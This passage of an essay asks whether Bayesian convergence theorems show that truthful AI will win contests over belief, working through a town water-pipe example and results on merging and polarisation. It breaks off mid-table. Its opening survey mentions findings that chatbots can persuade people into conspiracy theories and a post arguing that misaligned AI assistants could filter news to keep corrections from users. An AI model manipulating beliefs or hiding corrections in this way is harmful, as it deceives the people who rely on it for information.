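# Do long-run convergence theorems show that truthful AI will win contests over belief?

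## State the claim that truth wins in the long run so that it can be tested

Bayesian convergence theorems are results in probability theory about what happens to people's beliefs as evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of them in 1962. It shows that, under certain conditions, two people who watch the same stream of evidence end up making nearly the same predictions. These theorems bear on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's minds in conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested could talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. Some people expect truthful systems to win anyway, because evidence for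 the truth keeps accumulating. If they are right, a society that has truthful AI can be patient in dealing with untruthful AI.

The long-run exposure argument is that people who keep encountering truthful information will end up believing the truth, whatever else they hear. A truthful AI system, as defined here, asserts only what is accurate but may choose which accurate things to say. This is roughly what *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early survey of AI persuasion, calls the "narrow" notion of truthfulness. A "broad" notion would also forbid using true statements to mislead. The survey rates the broad notion as probably more desirable and the narrow one as more feasible.

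### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People meet truthful information repeatedly, and they go on meeting it.
2. Each item favours the truth on average. Some items mislead, but the balance points the right way.
3. The effects add up. What a person learned last month still counts when the next item arrives.
4. So, given enough time, people's beliefs end at the truth.

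Each of the premises is plausible. On the first, *Chatbots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks chatbots could become a default place for factual answers within a decade, though he does not think this inevitable. On the second, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested popular chatbots and search engines with questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results fared worse. This is evidence about the answers people get when they ask, but it doesn't show how much those answers change what they believe.

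Costello and colleagues also set out a more general reason to believe the second premise, without endorsing it. On this view, true claims have more and better supporting evidence than false ones. If people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and AI makes arguments very easy to produce, then the side with the better evidence should gain. A truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect of arguing for a true claim, other things equal. Costello and colleagues also give the opposing case, that an argument may need only things that look like facts, and that a persuader who is free to invent can pick the most compelling argument, true or not.

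The third premise gets less attention than it should. It fails if people forget, or drift back to their old view between one item and the next. Less obviously, it also fails if the items repeat each other, since ten articles that all copy one laboratory report provide about as much evidence as the report alone.

### From Milton to chatbots

The hope that truth wins in the long run is much older than AI. In *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, John Milton asked who had ever known truth to lose a free and open encounter with falsehood. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill counted the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He made a weaker long-run claim, that persecutors may extinguish a true opinion many times but in the course of ages someone will generally rediscover it. In 1919 Oliver Wendell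 Holmes, dissenting in the US Supreme Court, wrote that the best test of truth is "the power of the thought to get ..." in a competitive market. Later writers called this idea the "marketplace of ideas", a phrase Holmes did not use.

People disagree about whether anyone in this tradition believed that truth must win. Emerson Sykes, a free speech lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the marketplace metaphor assumes truth will inevitably win, and says that nothing about truth is inevitable. Strossen and Lukianoff, in *Does free speech 'inevitably' lead towards truth?*, answer that serious advocates of free speech claim only that open discussion brings people nearer the truth than censorship does. Strossen notes that Holmes hedged heavily, even calling the constitutional theory of free speech an experiment. This reply seems right as a reading of Holmes, but it doesn't support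 the long-run exposure argument, which predicts where beliefs end up. The comparative claim can be true even if truth loses most of its contests, as long as it would lose more of them under censorship.

The AI version of this claim mostly dates from 2026. An earlier law paper, *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024), called ChatGPT the most qualified engine so far for putting the marketplace theory into practice, but treated absolute truth as unattainable. Matthews gives the fullest statement of the hope in *Pro-social media*. He distinguishes media that make a population's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from those that make them converge, such as American network television in the 1960s. He suggests that LLMs belong with television because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. His example is Grok, the chatbot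 from Elon Musk's xAI, which gave users on Musk's platform an account of a police shooting that many of them did not want to hear. The philosopher Dan Williams makes the related point that social media moved influence from experts to the public and LLMs move it back. Roper (2026) quotes him with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

These hopes concern shared facts and expert opinion, and getting from there to truth takes a further step. *Citations needed*, a LessWrong post about building better public knowledge bases, comes closer to the full argument. It favors giving people the fullest picture possible and letting them find their way, because "evidence adds up". It also quotes a claim that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of whoever is right, but the quoted claim is limited to ideal circumstances, which may never occur.

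Experimental researchers state the claim even more conditionally. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) write that a truth advantage "might be cause for optimism", because people who talk to LLMs and to other people with varied perspectives might then drift toward the truth. But they don't endorse the claim, and they immediately explain why the advantage in their own data looks fragile.

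The doubters attack different premises. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the first and third. It answers the objection that "truth will win out" by arguing that corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, or reach them and change nothing, and that an AI assistant that filters and summarises the news is well placed to keep corrections out. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, disputes the second premise. It suggests that ideas that track the truth now have some edge in spreading, and that better persuasion technology would shrink that edge. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna fears that a few powerful actors could dominate the supply of arguments from which everyone else draws. Skeptical Science, a climate website, describes a good outcome in which models restore a shared reality and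 a bad one in which people seek out models trained to reinforce their existing views.

The matter is unsettled. Kotran (2026) could answer only "Definitely maybe" to the question in his title, *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*

### Four things "wins" can mean

People on both sides use "truth wins" to mean different outcomes. To separate these outcomes, suppose a town will soon vote on replacing its water pipes. Residents disagree about whether the old pipes leach lead into the water, and the pipes do leach lead.

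In the weakest outcome, two residents' probabilities for all future observations, such as the next water test or the next headline, become and stay arbitrarily close. Blackwell and Dubins studied this outcome, which is called merging of opinions. The residents can still disagree about whether a long-dead mayor knew of the lead, even if they make identical predictions about everything they will ever see, because no document or witness may ever surface to settle it.

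A second outcome is convergence to the truth, in which a resident's probability that the pipes leach lead approaches 1. This concerns only one person and a fact.

Two residents might instead come to agree on the disputed claim itself. If both converge to the truth, they will agree, but they can also agree on the false claim that the pipes are safe. Matthews writes that the network news of the 1960s did bring Americans together, but around a limited and slanted consensus. So if we find evidence that chatbots make people's views more alike, it will be evidence of agreement, and we will need other evidence to show that those views are converging to the truth.

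The last outcome, that most voters believe the truth by the day of the vote, is the one that matters to the town. It depends on how quickly and how widely beliefs change, as well as on whether they move toward the truth. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, is sceptical that any persuader can achieve this. Its authors expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and they expect durable, large-scale change in public opinion to remain difficult even with AI. This reasoning gives people less cause to fear AI lies, but also less reason to rely on truthful AI to persuade most voters in time.

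### How a belief moves

To see how fast evidence could work at its best, one needs a little probability. A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before taking account of some evidence, and a posterior is the probability the same person assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It takes its simplest form in odds: a person who gives a claim a 75% chance holds odds of 3 to 1 on it, because 75 is three times 25. The rule is

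posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them where they were, however vivid the evidence.

Multiplying many ratios together is awkward, so it is usual to take logarithms:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

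Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below. With natural logarithms, 99% corresponds to about 4.6 and 1% to about −4.6. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add, which is the precise sense of the third premise. Pieces of evidence are independent if, once the truth about the pipes is fixed, one gives no further clue to which way the next will point.

This version of the town example uses made-up numbers. Residents see a series of test results, news reports and chatbot answers about the pipes. Nobody has selected these items to favour a side. If the pipes leach lead, each item has a 60% chance of pointing to lead and a 40% chance of pointing to safe water. If the pipes are safe, the chances swap. Residents know all this and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

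An item that points to lead then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. It adds log 1.5, about 0.405, to the log-odds, and an item that points to safe water subtracts the same amount. For a resident at even odds, one good item raises the probability of lead from 50% to 60%. For a resident who starts at 1%, it raises the probability to about 1.5%. Since the pipes do leach lead, the average gain per item is

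0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 ≈ 0.081

To go from even odds to 99%, a resident must gain about 4.6 in log odds, which takes about 57 items at 0.081 per item. A resident who starts at 1% must gain twice as much and needs about 113 items.

These figures are averages, and individual results would vary by chance. After 57 items, a little under half of the residents who began at even odds would have reached 99%, and about 6 in 100 would still think the water is probably safe, because the items they happened to see were misleading. After 200 items, about 98 in 100 would have reached 99%.

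As the number of items grows without limit, each resident's belief converges to the truth "with probability one". This phrase recurs in the theorems and means that exceptions are possible but have a total probability of zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, but the probability of that is zero. Similarly, a resident could meet misleading items forever, but the probability that the long-run share of good items settles anywhere other than 60% is zero. Convergence with probability one doesn't specify how long a belief will take to get close to the truth.

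Whether the truth wins the town's vote depends on when the vote is held. If one item arrives each week and the vote is in 13 weeks, about 77 in 100 residents who began at even odds would by then lean toward the truth, which is enough to carry a vote. Among residents who began at 1%, the average log-odds would correspond to a belief of only about 3%. Such a resident would pass 50% only if all 13 items pointed the right way, which happens to roughly one person in 770. The truth would therefore lose the vote in the second group by a wide margin, even though every resident in both groups converges to the truth with probability one.

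The 60% figure describes everything a resident hears, so truth need not win "whatever else they hear." Suppose a persuader adds one item for every item in the original stream, and residents who take the persuader's items at face value lose 0.1 on average from each. The truthful stream is unchanged, but each pair of items now moves beliefs the wrong way by about 0.019, and more exposure makes matters worse. The second premise therefore has to cover all the information residents receive, and a truthful AI can guarantee only its own share of that.

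The example's assumptions favor the truth as much as they reasonably could, so each needs checking. Which starting beliefs does the mathematics allow, and what exactly did Blackwell and Dubins prove? Do people on opposite sides read the same item the same way? Who selects the items, and do readers know how? Do people's present beliefs determine what they see next? Does competition between AI persuaders bring the truth to light? Experiments are needed to find out whether true claims persuade better than false ones, how long the effects last, and how many people they reach.

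## Check what Blackwell and Dubins proved and which priors it needs

Residents in the town example differ only in their starting odds. They all know how often an item misleads and read each item the same way. Blackwell and Dubins proved more generally that two people's predictions will converge if they agree about what is impossible, even if they disagree about nearly everything else, including how one observation bears on the next. Agreeing about what is impossible is easy in the town, but in richer settings it assumes a great deal of shared belief.

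### The theorem

Two people watch the same endless record grow one observation at a time. Before it starts, each assigns a probability to every event that the complete record could settle, such as "the next observation points to lead" or "in the long run, more than half of all observations point to lead". Their two assignments are P and Q. After n observations, each person uses Bayes' rule to get a conditional distribution, which is a new set of probabilities for everything still to come, given what they have seen.

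The theorem uses two technical terms. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest gap between them on any single event. It runs from 0, when they agree about everything, to 1, when one person is certain of something that the other rules out. Write d_n for this distance between the two conditional distributions after n observations:

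d_n = the largest value of |P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations)|, over all future events A

The 1962 theorem, as set out in QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, is that if Q ≪ P, then d_n goes to zero with Q-probability one. The person whose probabilities are Q is therefore certain that the two people's opinions will merge. If P ≪ Q as well, both people are certain of it. The theorem also requires that the conditional distributions exist, which they do for ordinary records of numbers or yes-or-no results.

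This is a strong kind of agreement, because the two people come to agree about the next observation and about every pattern that might show up over the infinite future.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows people to have different priors but requires them to have common information, though it is commonly described as needing a shared prior. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem does need a shared prior, and it concerns people with different private information. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives a better summary of Blackwell and Dubins's result, which is that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that one person can give an event a probability of 99% and another 1% without breaking this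 condition. The condition fails if one gives the event zero probability and the other gives it one in a million.

### Why the predictions merge

The proof follows a single number as the record grows, and the town example illustrates it. Let P be the probabilities of a resident who starts at even odds on lead, and Q those of a resident who starts at 1%. Because Q ≪ P, the density Z = dQ/dP exists. Roughly, Z is how many times more probable a complete record is under Q than under P. In the town it has only two values. It is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 on records where 60% of items point to lead, and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 on records where 40% do.

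Because nobody ever sees a complete record, the even-odds resident can only work out Z_n, the expected value of Z given the first n items. Z_n starts at 1 and always equals the probability of the items so far under Q divided by their probability under P. Its expected next value is always its present value, which makes it a martingale. A theorem of Joseph Doob's shows that such a martingale converges, here to Z. This happens with P-probability one and therefore, because Q ≪ P, with Q-probability one as well.

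Once Z_n has stopped moving, the two residents must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. If they still disagreed much about the next item, its arrival would change the ratio. QuantEcon's lecture turns this idea into an exact formula:

d_n = (expected value under P of |Z − Z_n|, given the first n observations) ÷ (2 × Z_n)

The numerator goes to zero. Z can be very large on some records, so the proof caps it at a big number, establishes the limit for the capped part, and shows that the remainder vanishes as the cap rises. The fraction might still not go to zero if the denominator, Z_n, also did, but Q gives probability zero to the records on which that happens.

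In the town, d_n is the gap between the two residents' probabilities of lead, because the long-run share of items would reveal the answer. If each item moves the log-odds by the average amount, then after 57 items Z_n is about 0.04, which is close to its final value of 0.02 in absolute terms but twice as large, and d_n is still 0.48. After 113 items, Z_n is within about 1% of its final value and d_n is 0.01.

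Between the start and item 57, the disagreement grows much larger before it shrinks. The gap begins at 49 percentage points and reaches about 82 after 28 items, because the even-odds resident has risen to 91% while the other has reached only 9%. This can happen with other numbers too. In a small QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, even the expected distance rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after the first observation, then falls to zero after the second. So if surveys show two groups moving apart as evidence comes in, we can't tell from that alone whether they will merge later.

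### Two pairs of forecasters

A coin makes the condition easier to see. Ruth and Sam don't know the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. Ruth holds a Beta(1,1) prior, which spreads her belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Sam holds a Beta(8,2) prior, which leans toward heads. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the forecast for the next toss has a simple form:

probability of heads = (a + heads so far) ÷ (a + b + tosses so far)

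Suppose 60% of the tosses come up heads. These numbers are invented for illustration, and every value after the first in the last column is a close approximation.

| Tosses seen | Ruth's forecast | Sam's forecast | Gap on next toss | Largest gap on any future event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 30 points | 0.54 |
| 100 | 59.8% | 61.8% | 2.0 points | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 59.998% | 60.020% | 0.02 points | 0.018 |

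The forecasts for the next toss converge quickly. The distance Blackwell and Dubins used shrinks more slowly because it also covers forecasts about the distant future that small differences in belief about the bias still affect.

Ruth and Sam meet the condition in both directions, since neither rules out any range of biases that the other allows. But both give probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.6, just as a dart thrown at a line has probability zero of hitting any point named in advance. If the bias is exactly 0.6, the record belongs to a set that both had given probability zero, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover it. Ruth and Sam still merge, because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a different result about the shape of posteriors in well-behaved models.

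Now suppose Carol is certain that the bias is 0.6 and Dave is certain that it is 0.7. No toss changes either mind, so their forecasts for the next toss stay 10 percentage points apart forever. Their total variation distance is always 1, because Carol is certain that 60% of tosses will be heads in the long run and Dave gives that event probability zero.

Yet Carol and Dave both assign a positive probability to every finite record of heads and tails. They disagree about what is possible only for infinite records, so neither will ever see finite evidence that they had ruled out.

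*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) gives a second proof of the theorem, built around bets like the following one. Suppose Carol pays Dave $7 for each head, and Dave pays Carol $13 for each tail. Dave, who puts the chance of heads at 0.7, expects to gain 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = $1 a toss. Carol, who puts it at 0.6, expects him to lose 0.4 × 13 − 0.6 × 7 = $1 a toss. By the law of large numbers, Dave is certain that his average winnings will settle at $1 a toss, and Carol is certain of minus $1.

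Miller and Sanchirico showed how to construct such bets for any two people who keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount. Each bet is resolved before the next begins, which lets them apply a law of large numbers even when the observations depend on one another. So if a disagreement never dies down, there is an event, such as "Dave's average winnings settle at $1", that one person thinks possible and the other thinks impossible. If there is no such event, the disagreement must die down, as the theorem states.

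Miller and Sanchirico's betting proof is easier to follow than the martingale proof, and they meant it to make the theorem seem less impressive. If persistent disagreement is always disagreement about what is possible, then assuming agreement about what is possible comes close to assuming the conclusion. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had made this connection exact in 1994 by proving that absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for merging.

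### Learning the truth takes other theorems

Other theorems bear more directly on the long-run exposure argument, which predicts that people will believe the truth. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage considered a person who gives positive probability to each of a finite number of hypotheses and then watches a long series of independent observations. If the hypotheses imply different patterns of observations, this person should expect to become nearly certain of the true one. The town example is a case of Savage's result. Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 covers unknowns with a continuous range, such as the bias of a coin. It shows that the posterior concentrates around the true value, except for a set of values to which the person's own prior gives probability zero.

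Both results depend on identification, the condition that different answers would produce different long-run patterns in the evidence. Merging doesn't require this condition because it concerns only the observations, so opinions can merge while questions like the one about the long-dead mayor stay open. Philosophers who work on merging often exclude such questions at the start. Nielsen and Stewart, for example, assume that the evidence eventually settles every event under discussion.

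The theorem bears on truth if Q is the process that really produces the record and P is one person's prior. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes this interpretation, under which merging means that the person's predictions eventually become accurate. An advocate of truthful AI would want this version, but it requires the person to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual process. A prior meets this condition if it has what Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", meaning that it puts at least some weight on the actual process. The resident who starts at 1% has such a prior, but Ruth, whose prior is flat, does not. Her forecast for the next toss approaches 60%, but she always gives zero probability to the long-run share being exactly 60%, so her distance from the true process stays at 1 forever.

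People can learn to predict accurately and still not learn the truth. If the town's chatbots would give the same answers whether or not the pipes leached lead, a resident could learn to predict those answers perfectly without learning anything about the lead.

Doob's exception, the set of values with prior probability zero, hardly matters for a coin, because a prior that gives some weight to every range of biases will lead to the true one. But David Freedman showed in the 1960s that when an observation can take infinitely many values, the posterior can settle on a wrong answer even if the truth is in the prior's support, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a similar failure in a practical problem, estimating a quantity from noisy measurements without knowing the shape of the noise. They used the Dirichlet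 process, a standard prior for unknown shapes. QuantEcon summarises the result by saying that the posterior can fail to converge to the true value even when that value lies in the support of the prior.

These failures matter to a resident who must work out, from the same stream of items, how reliable each newspaper and chatbot is and what kinds of mistakes it makes, as well as whether there is lead. In a problem that large, keeping an open mind in the everyday sense may not be enough. The failures don't affect a resident who knows how often items are misleading and only has to choose between "lead" and "no lead".

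### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, who watched 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average distance between them was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. At the town's pace of one item a week, 2,000 items would take 38 years. By then, though, their forecasts for the next toss would differ by only about a third of a percentage point, which is agreement for many practical purposes.

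The theorem also assumes that both people see the same record, so it doesn't cover residents who read different newspapers, ask different chatbots, or see different selections of the same test results.

The theorem also assumes that people are certain of what they observed. Suppose a resident half-hears a test result on the radio and is only 80% sure that it pointed to lead. Philosophers model this with Jeffrey conditioning, a generalisation of Bayes' rule in which an experience changes the probability of the evidence without raising it to 1. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extended the theorem to uncertain evidence that is "solid", meaning that an experience leads both people to the same new probability for what they observed. When the evidence is "fluid", each person's new probability also depends on their old one, and their opinions may not merge.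 Much of what people learn from headlines and conversation is probably closer to fluid evidence.

*Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, describes a 1990 result by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld about merging in groups, and extends it to some kinds of uncertain evidence. If everyone's prior is a blend of the same finite list of mutually compatible priors, then after some point every pair in the group has close opinions. This would hold in the town if nobody started below 1% or above 99%, because all the residents would be close once the two most extreme were. If priors came arbitrarily close to zero, every pair of residents would still merge in time, but there would be no date by which all of them had.

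The theorem also assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require this. Pomatto and colleagues construct examples in which people satisfy all of these axioms and have compatible opinions, but still disagree persistently.

Finally, the guarantee holds only with Q-probability one. A person with probabilities Q should expect the guaranteed result, but it carries over to the real world only so far as Q gives some weight to how that world works.

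### How much agreement the condition assumes

Absolute continuity is a weak condition when the list of possibilities is short. Miller and Sanchirico observe that it then rules out only dogmatism, since people who all give every possibility some probability, however small, are compatible with one another. The condition is harder to meet for infinite records. There are uncountably many such records, so every prior must give probability zero to a vast number of them, and two people can easily differ on which ones.

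Even the prior that seems most neutral has this problem. Someone who treats each toss as a fair coin flip gives all sequences of 100 tosses the same probability, but is certain that heads will come up exactly half the time in the long run. Miller and Sanchirico call this prior "highly 'opinionated'".

Small differences can also break the condition. An old result by Shizuo Kakutani gives an exact test for forecasters who treat observations as independent, and QuantEcon works through an example. Two forecasters both expect readings scattered in a bell curve with the same spread. The first centers every reading on 0, and the second centers reading number m on 2/m, so they disagree by 2 about the first reading, by 1 about the second, and by less and less after that. Their forecasts merge. If the second forecaster instead centers reading number m on 2/√m, the disagreement about each reading still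 shrinks toward zero, but so slowly that the sum of the squared disagreements grows without limit. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future is then 1, and it stays at 1 however many readings they see.

In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico studied how often two people would satisfy the condition if nothing had coordinated their priors. They imagined drawing the two priors at random, with "random" defined very loosely, and showing both people an endless series of zeros and ones. The probability is zero that the two have any chance of coming to agree even about the next digit. Almost surely, each is certain that the series will be in a set to which the other gives probability zero.

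This result shows that Bayes' rule alone does not produce agreement. When two people's beliefs merge, it is because their priors already had a lot in common, so anyone who predicts that they will merge needs evidence of that common ground. Miller and Sanchirico draw much the same lesson, and ask economists to base their assumptions about beliefs on how people actually behave. The result does not estimate how often real people will fail to merge, because their beliefs are not random draws. People grow up in the same physical world, learn from overlapping teachers and expect tomorrow to resemble today.

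Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when two people are compatible only in part. They start from an existing result in measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, which splits any P into two components, one absolutely continuous with respect to Q and the other completely incompatible with it:

P = δ × (compatible part) + (1 − δ) × (incompatible part)

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the two people share evidence, meaning that Q never rules out a finite observation that P allows. Then the person with probabilities P should assign probability δ to merging with the other and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, in which case the distance between them goes to 1. Any other outcome, such as settling at a distance of 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever, has probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart proved this and call it the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. The original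 theorem is the case in which δ is 1.

Tess, another imaginary forecaster, shows how the law works and why "polarize" can mislead. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin is like the one Ruth imagines, with an unknown bias, and a 20% chance that someone built it to have a bias of exactly 0.7. Ruth gives an exact 0.7 probability zero, so δ is 0.8, and Tess should give a 20% probability to polarizing with Ruth. If that happened, the coin would come up heads 70% of the time. Tess would become sure that the bias is exactly 0.7, and Ruth would become sure that it is extremely close to 0.7. Their distance would go to 1 because Ruth would still give an exact 0.7 probability zero, but their forecasts for the next toss would become practically identical.

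The law therefore covers both Tess and Ruth, whose disagreement no voter would ever notice, and Carol and Dave, who stay 10 points apart on every toss. Total variation distance doesn't separate these cases. Kalai and Lehrer defined a less demanding standard, weak merging, which requires agreement only about events a limited number of steps ahead. This seems closer to what the town needs. Tess and Ruth always merge weakly, as do the forecasters whose disagreement fades with the square root of m, but Carol and Dave do not. The 1997 result about random priors also applies to weak merging, so it doesn't hold in general either.

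### Can anyone justify the condition?

One defence is that rational people ought to have compatible priors. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this requirement is hard even to state. Absolute continuity is a relation between two priors, so the rule has to specify what people's priors should be absolutely continuous with, and in large spaces no single prior could serve for everyone. Another defence, suggested by the philosopher John Earman, is that decisions about what gets zero probability help to define a scientific community, so people who work in the same science already have compatible priors. Nielsen and Stewart find this close to circular, because if compatible priors are what makes a community, then communities have them by definition. Earman's suggestion also helps little with a town where people disagree about which experts to trust.

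A more recent proposal tries to explain the condition in terms of something people might plausibly share. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando considers people whose priors a computer could calculate. For each such prior, an infinite record counts as algorithmically random if it is unpredictable step by step and passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. If someone believes a coin is fair, for example, a random record of its tosses must, among other things, have half heads in the long run. Zaffora Blando proves that if every record random by one person's standard is also random by the other's, their opinions will merge.

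The proposal doesn't weaken the requirement, because the proof works by showing that shared standards of randomness imply absolute continuity. The idea is attractive because two people could disagree about many probabilities and still share a sense of what a normal record looks like. But sharing a standard of randomness is stricter than absolute continuity for several definitions of randomness, and equivalent to it for others. The one definition in the study that gives a weaker condition, weak 1-randomness, is too weak to guarantee merging. Zaffora Blando's result is best read as an account of what absolute continuity involves, namely agreement in advance about which long-run regularities the evidence will show, which Ruth and Sam have and Carol and Dave lack.

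### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Every convergence theorem in this section holds "with probability one", where the probability is the learner's own. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that such theorems show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will end up certain of the true hypothesis, not that they will in fact do so.

Gordon Belot turned this observation into an objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013); "orgulity" is an old word for pride. He argued that the theorems are a liability for Bayesians because they rule out a "reasonable epistemological modesty". He showed that, for many questions about an infinite record, an open-minded Bayesian fails to find the truth on typical records, where "typical" has the sense used in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. Yet she must give the whole set of records on which she fails probability zero.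 Belot thinks a reasonable person would allow some chance of failing.

Huttegger replied, in a separate paper from the one on uncertain evidence, that much of the worry goes away if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. Success is certain only in the infinite limit, which nobody reaches. At every finite stage, a Bayesian can and should admit that she may be badly wrong. The town's residents admit this, since they can work out that after 57 items about 6 in 100 people who began at even odds will still lean the wrong way.

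Jessi Cisewski and colleagues criticized Belot's measure of size. In a coin-toss record that is typical in the topological sense, the share of heads never settles and keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. A person who treated such records as the normal case would have to hold extreme opinions about long-run frequencies, which would be immodest. Adam Elga focused instead on countable additivity. A Bayesian who gives up that rule can be coherent without being certain that she will converge.

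Belot's critics seem to have mostly won the dispute about whether Bayesians are irrational. But Glymour's point survives all of the replies, and it matters to anyone deciding how far to trust truthful AI. A resident who gives lead a probability of exactly zero can apply Bayes' rule without a mistake and be certain, as the theorem requires, that her beliefs will converge to the truth. She will still believe the pipes are safe however many items she sees, so her certainty that evidence would correct her doesn't show that it will.

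Very few people need to be in that position on a simple factual question. A resident who gives lead one chance in a billion would need about 312 average items to reach 99%, or six years at one a week. That is too late for the vote, but it is a short time for such an extreme prior, because the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against lead. The calculation depends much less on stubborn opinions about the pipes than on the residents' assumption that an item points the right way 60% of the time. Residents also need compatible beliefs about the sources, and even those who have them can read the same report in opposite ways for a long time.

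## Check whether both sides read the evidence the same way

Suppose two residents have read the same items for years and now make the same predictions about everything they will read next. Both expect 60% of future items to point to lead. One thinks this is because the pipes leach lead. The other thinks the town's reporters and chatbots favor alarming stories and would produce 60% whether or not the water contained lead. Their opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, but they disagree about the pipes as much as before.

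They lack identification. "Lead, with fair reporting" and "no lead, with alarmist reporting" produce the same long-run pattern, so no number of items can show which is true. The residents in the original example had identification because they all knew that an item points the right way 60% of the time. Real people have to work out how far to trust an item while they are working out what is true. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found that a vanishingly small amount of doubt about how to read the evidence can be enough to keep two people from agreeing.

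### What a little doubt does

Acemoglu and colleagues' model has two possible states of the world and an endless series of public signals, each of which takes one of two values. In the town, the states are "lead" and "safe", and each item points to one or the other. A person starts with a prior probability that there is lead and, for each state, a probability distribution over the share of items that will point to lead in the long run. The standard model puts all the probability on a single share in each state, such as 60% if there is lead and 40% if there isn't. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that every share from 0 to 100% gets some weight in both states, however little, which they call full support.

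After endlessly many items, chance has averaged out and the whole record comes down to one number, ρ, the share of items that pointed to lead. All that remains is to compare how strongly the person had expected that number in each state:

R(ρ) = weight given to shares near ρ if the pipes are safe ÷ weight given to shares near ρ if they leach lead

long-run odds on lead = prior odds on lead ÷ R(ρ)

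R is the asymptotic likelihood ratio. If it is close to zero, the person becomes nearly certain of lead. If it is 1, the person ends up back at their prior and has learned nothing about the pipes from all the evidence they read.

Two imaginary residents, Nora and Omar, have priors on lead of 1/3 and 2/3. Nora is 99% sure that items point the right way almost exactly 60% of the time. Omar is 99% sure that the figure is almost exactly 80%, because he thinks lead would be hard to miss. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the items carry no information, in which case any mix of them is as likely with lead as without it.

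If the share settles at 60%, Nora has seen what she expected from leaching pipes, and her probability of lead goes almost to 1. Omar expected 80% or 20%, so he concludes that the reporters don't know what they are talking about and goes back to 2/3. If the share settles at 80%, Omar becomes nearly certain of lead and Nora goes back to 1/3. At any share that neither of them expected, both go back to their priors. Whatever the share, the long-run gap between them is at least about 1/3.

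Before the first item arrives, Nora is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and just as sure that Omar will not. Omar is equally sure of the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this disagreement can persist even as their doubt about how to read the evidence shrinks to nothing. Each person's confidence in learning the truth rises toward 1, but so can each person's confidence that they will still disagree. This can happen however close the two expected shares are, provided the narrow bands around them don't overlap.

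For every standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues construct some vanishing doubt that divides people, but other doubts of the same size are harmless.

They also found that beliefs can move closer together for a long time and then move apart. The table shows an example with invented numbers for Nora and Omar. Their bands are set at exactly 60% and 80%, and 60% of items are assumed to point to lead at every stage.

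| Items seen | Nora's probability of lead | Omar's probability of lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
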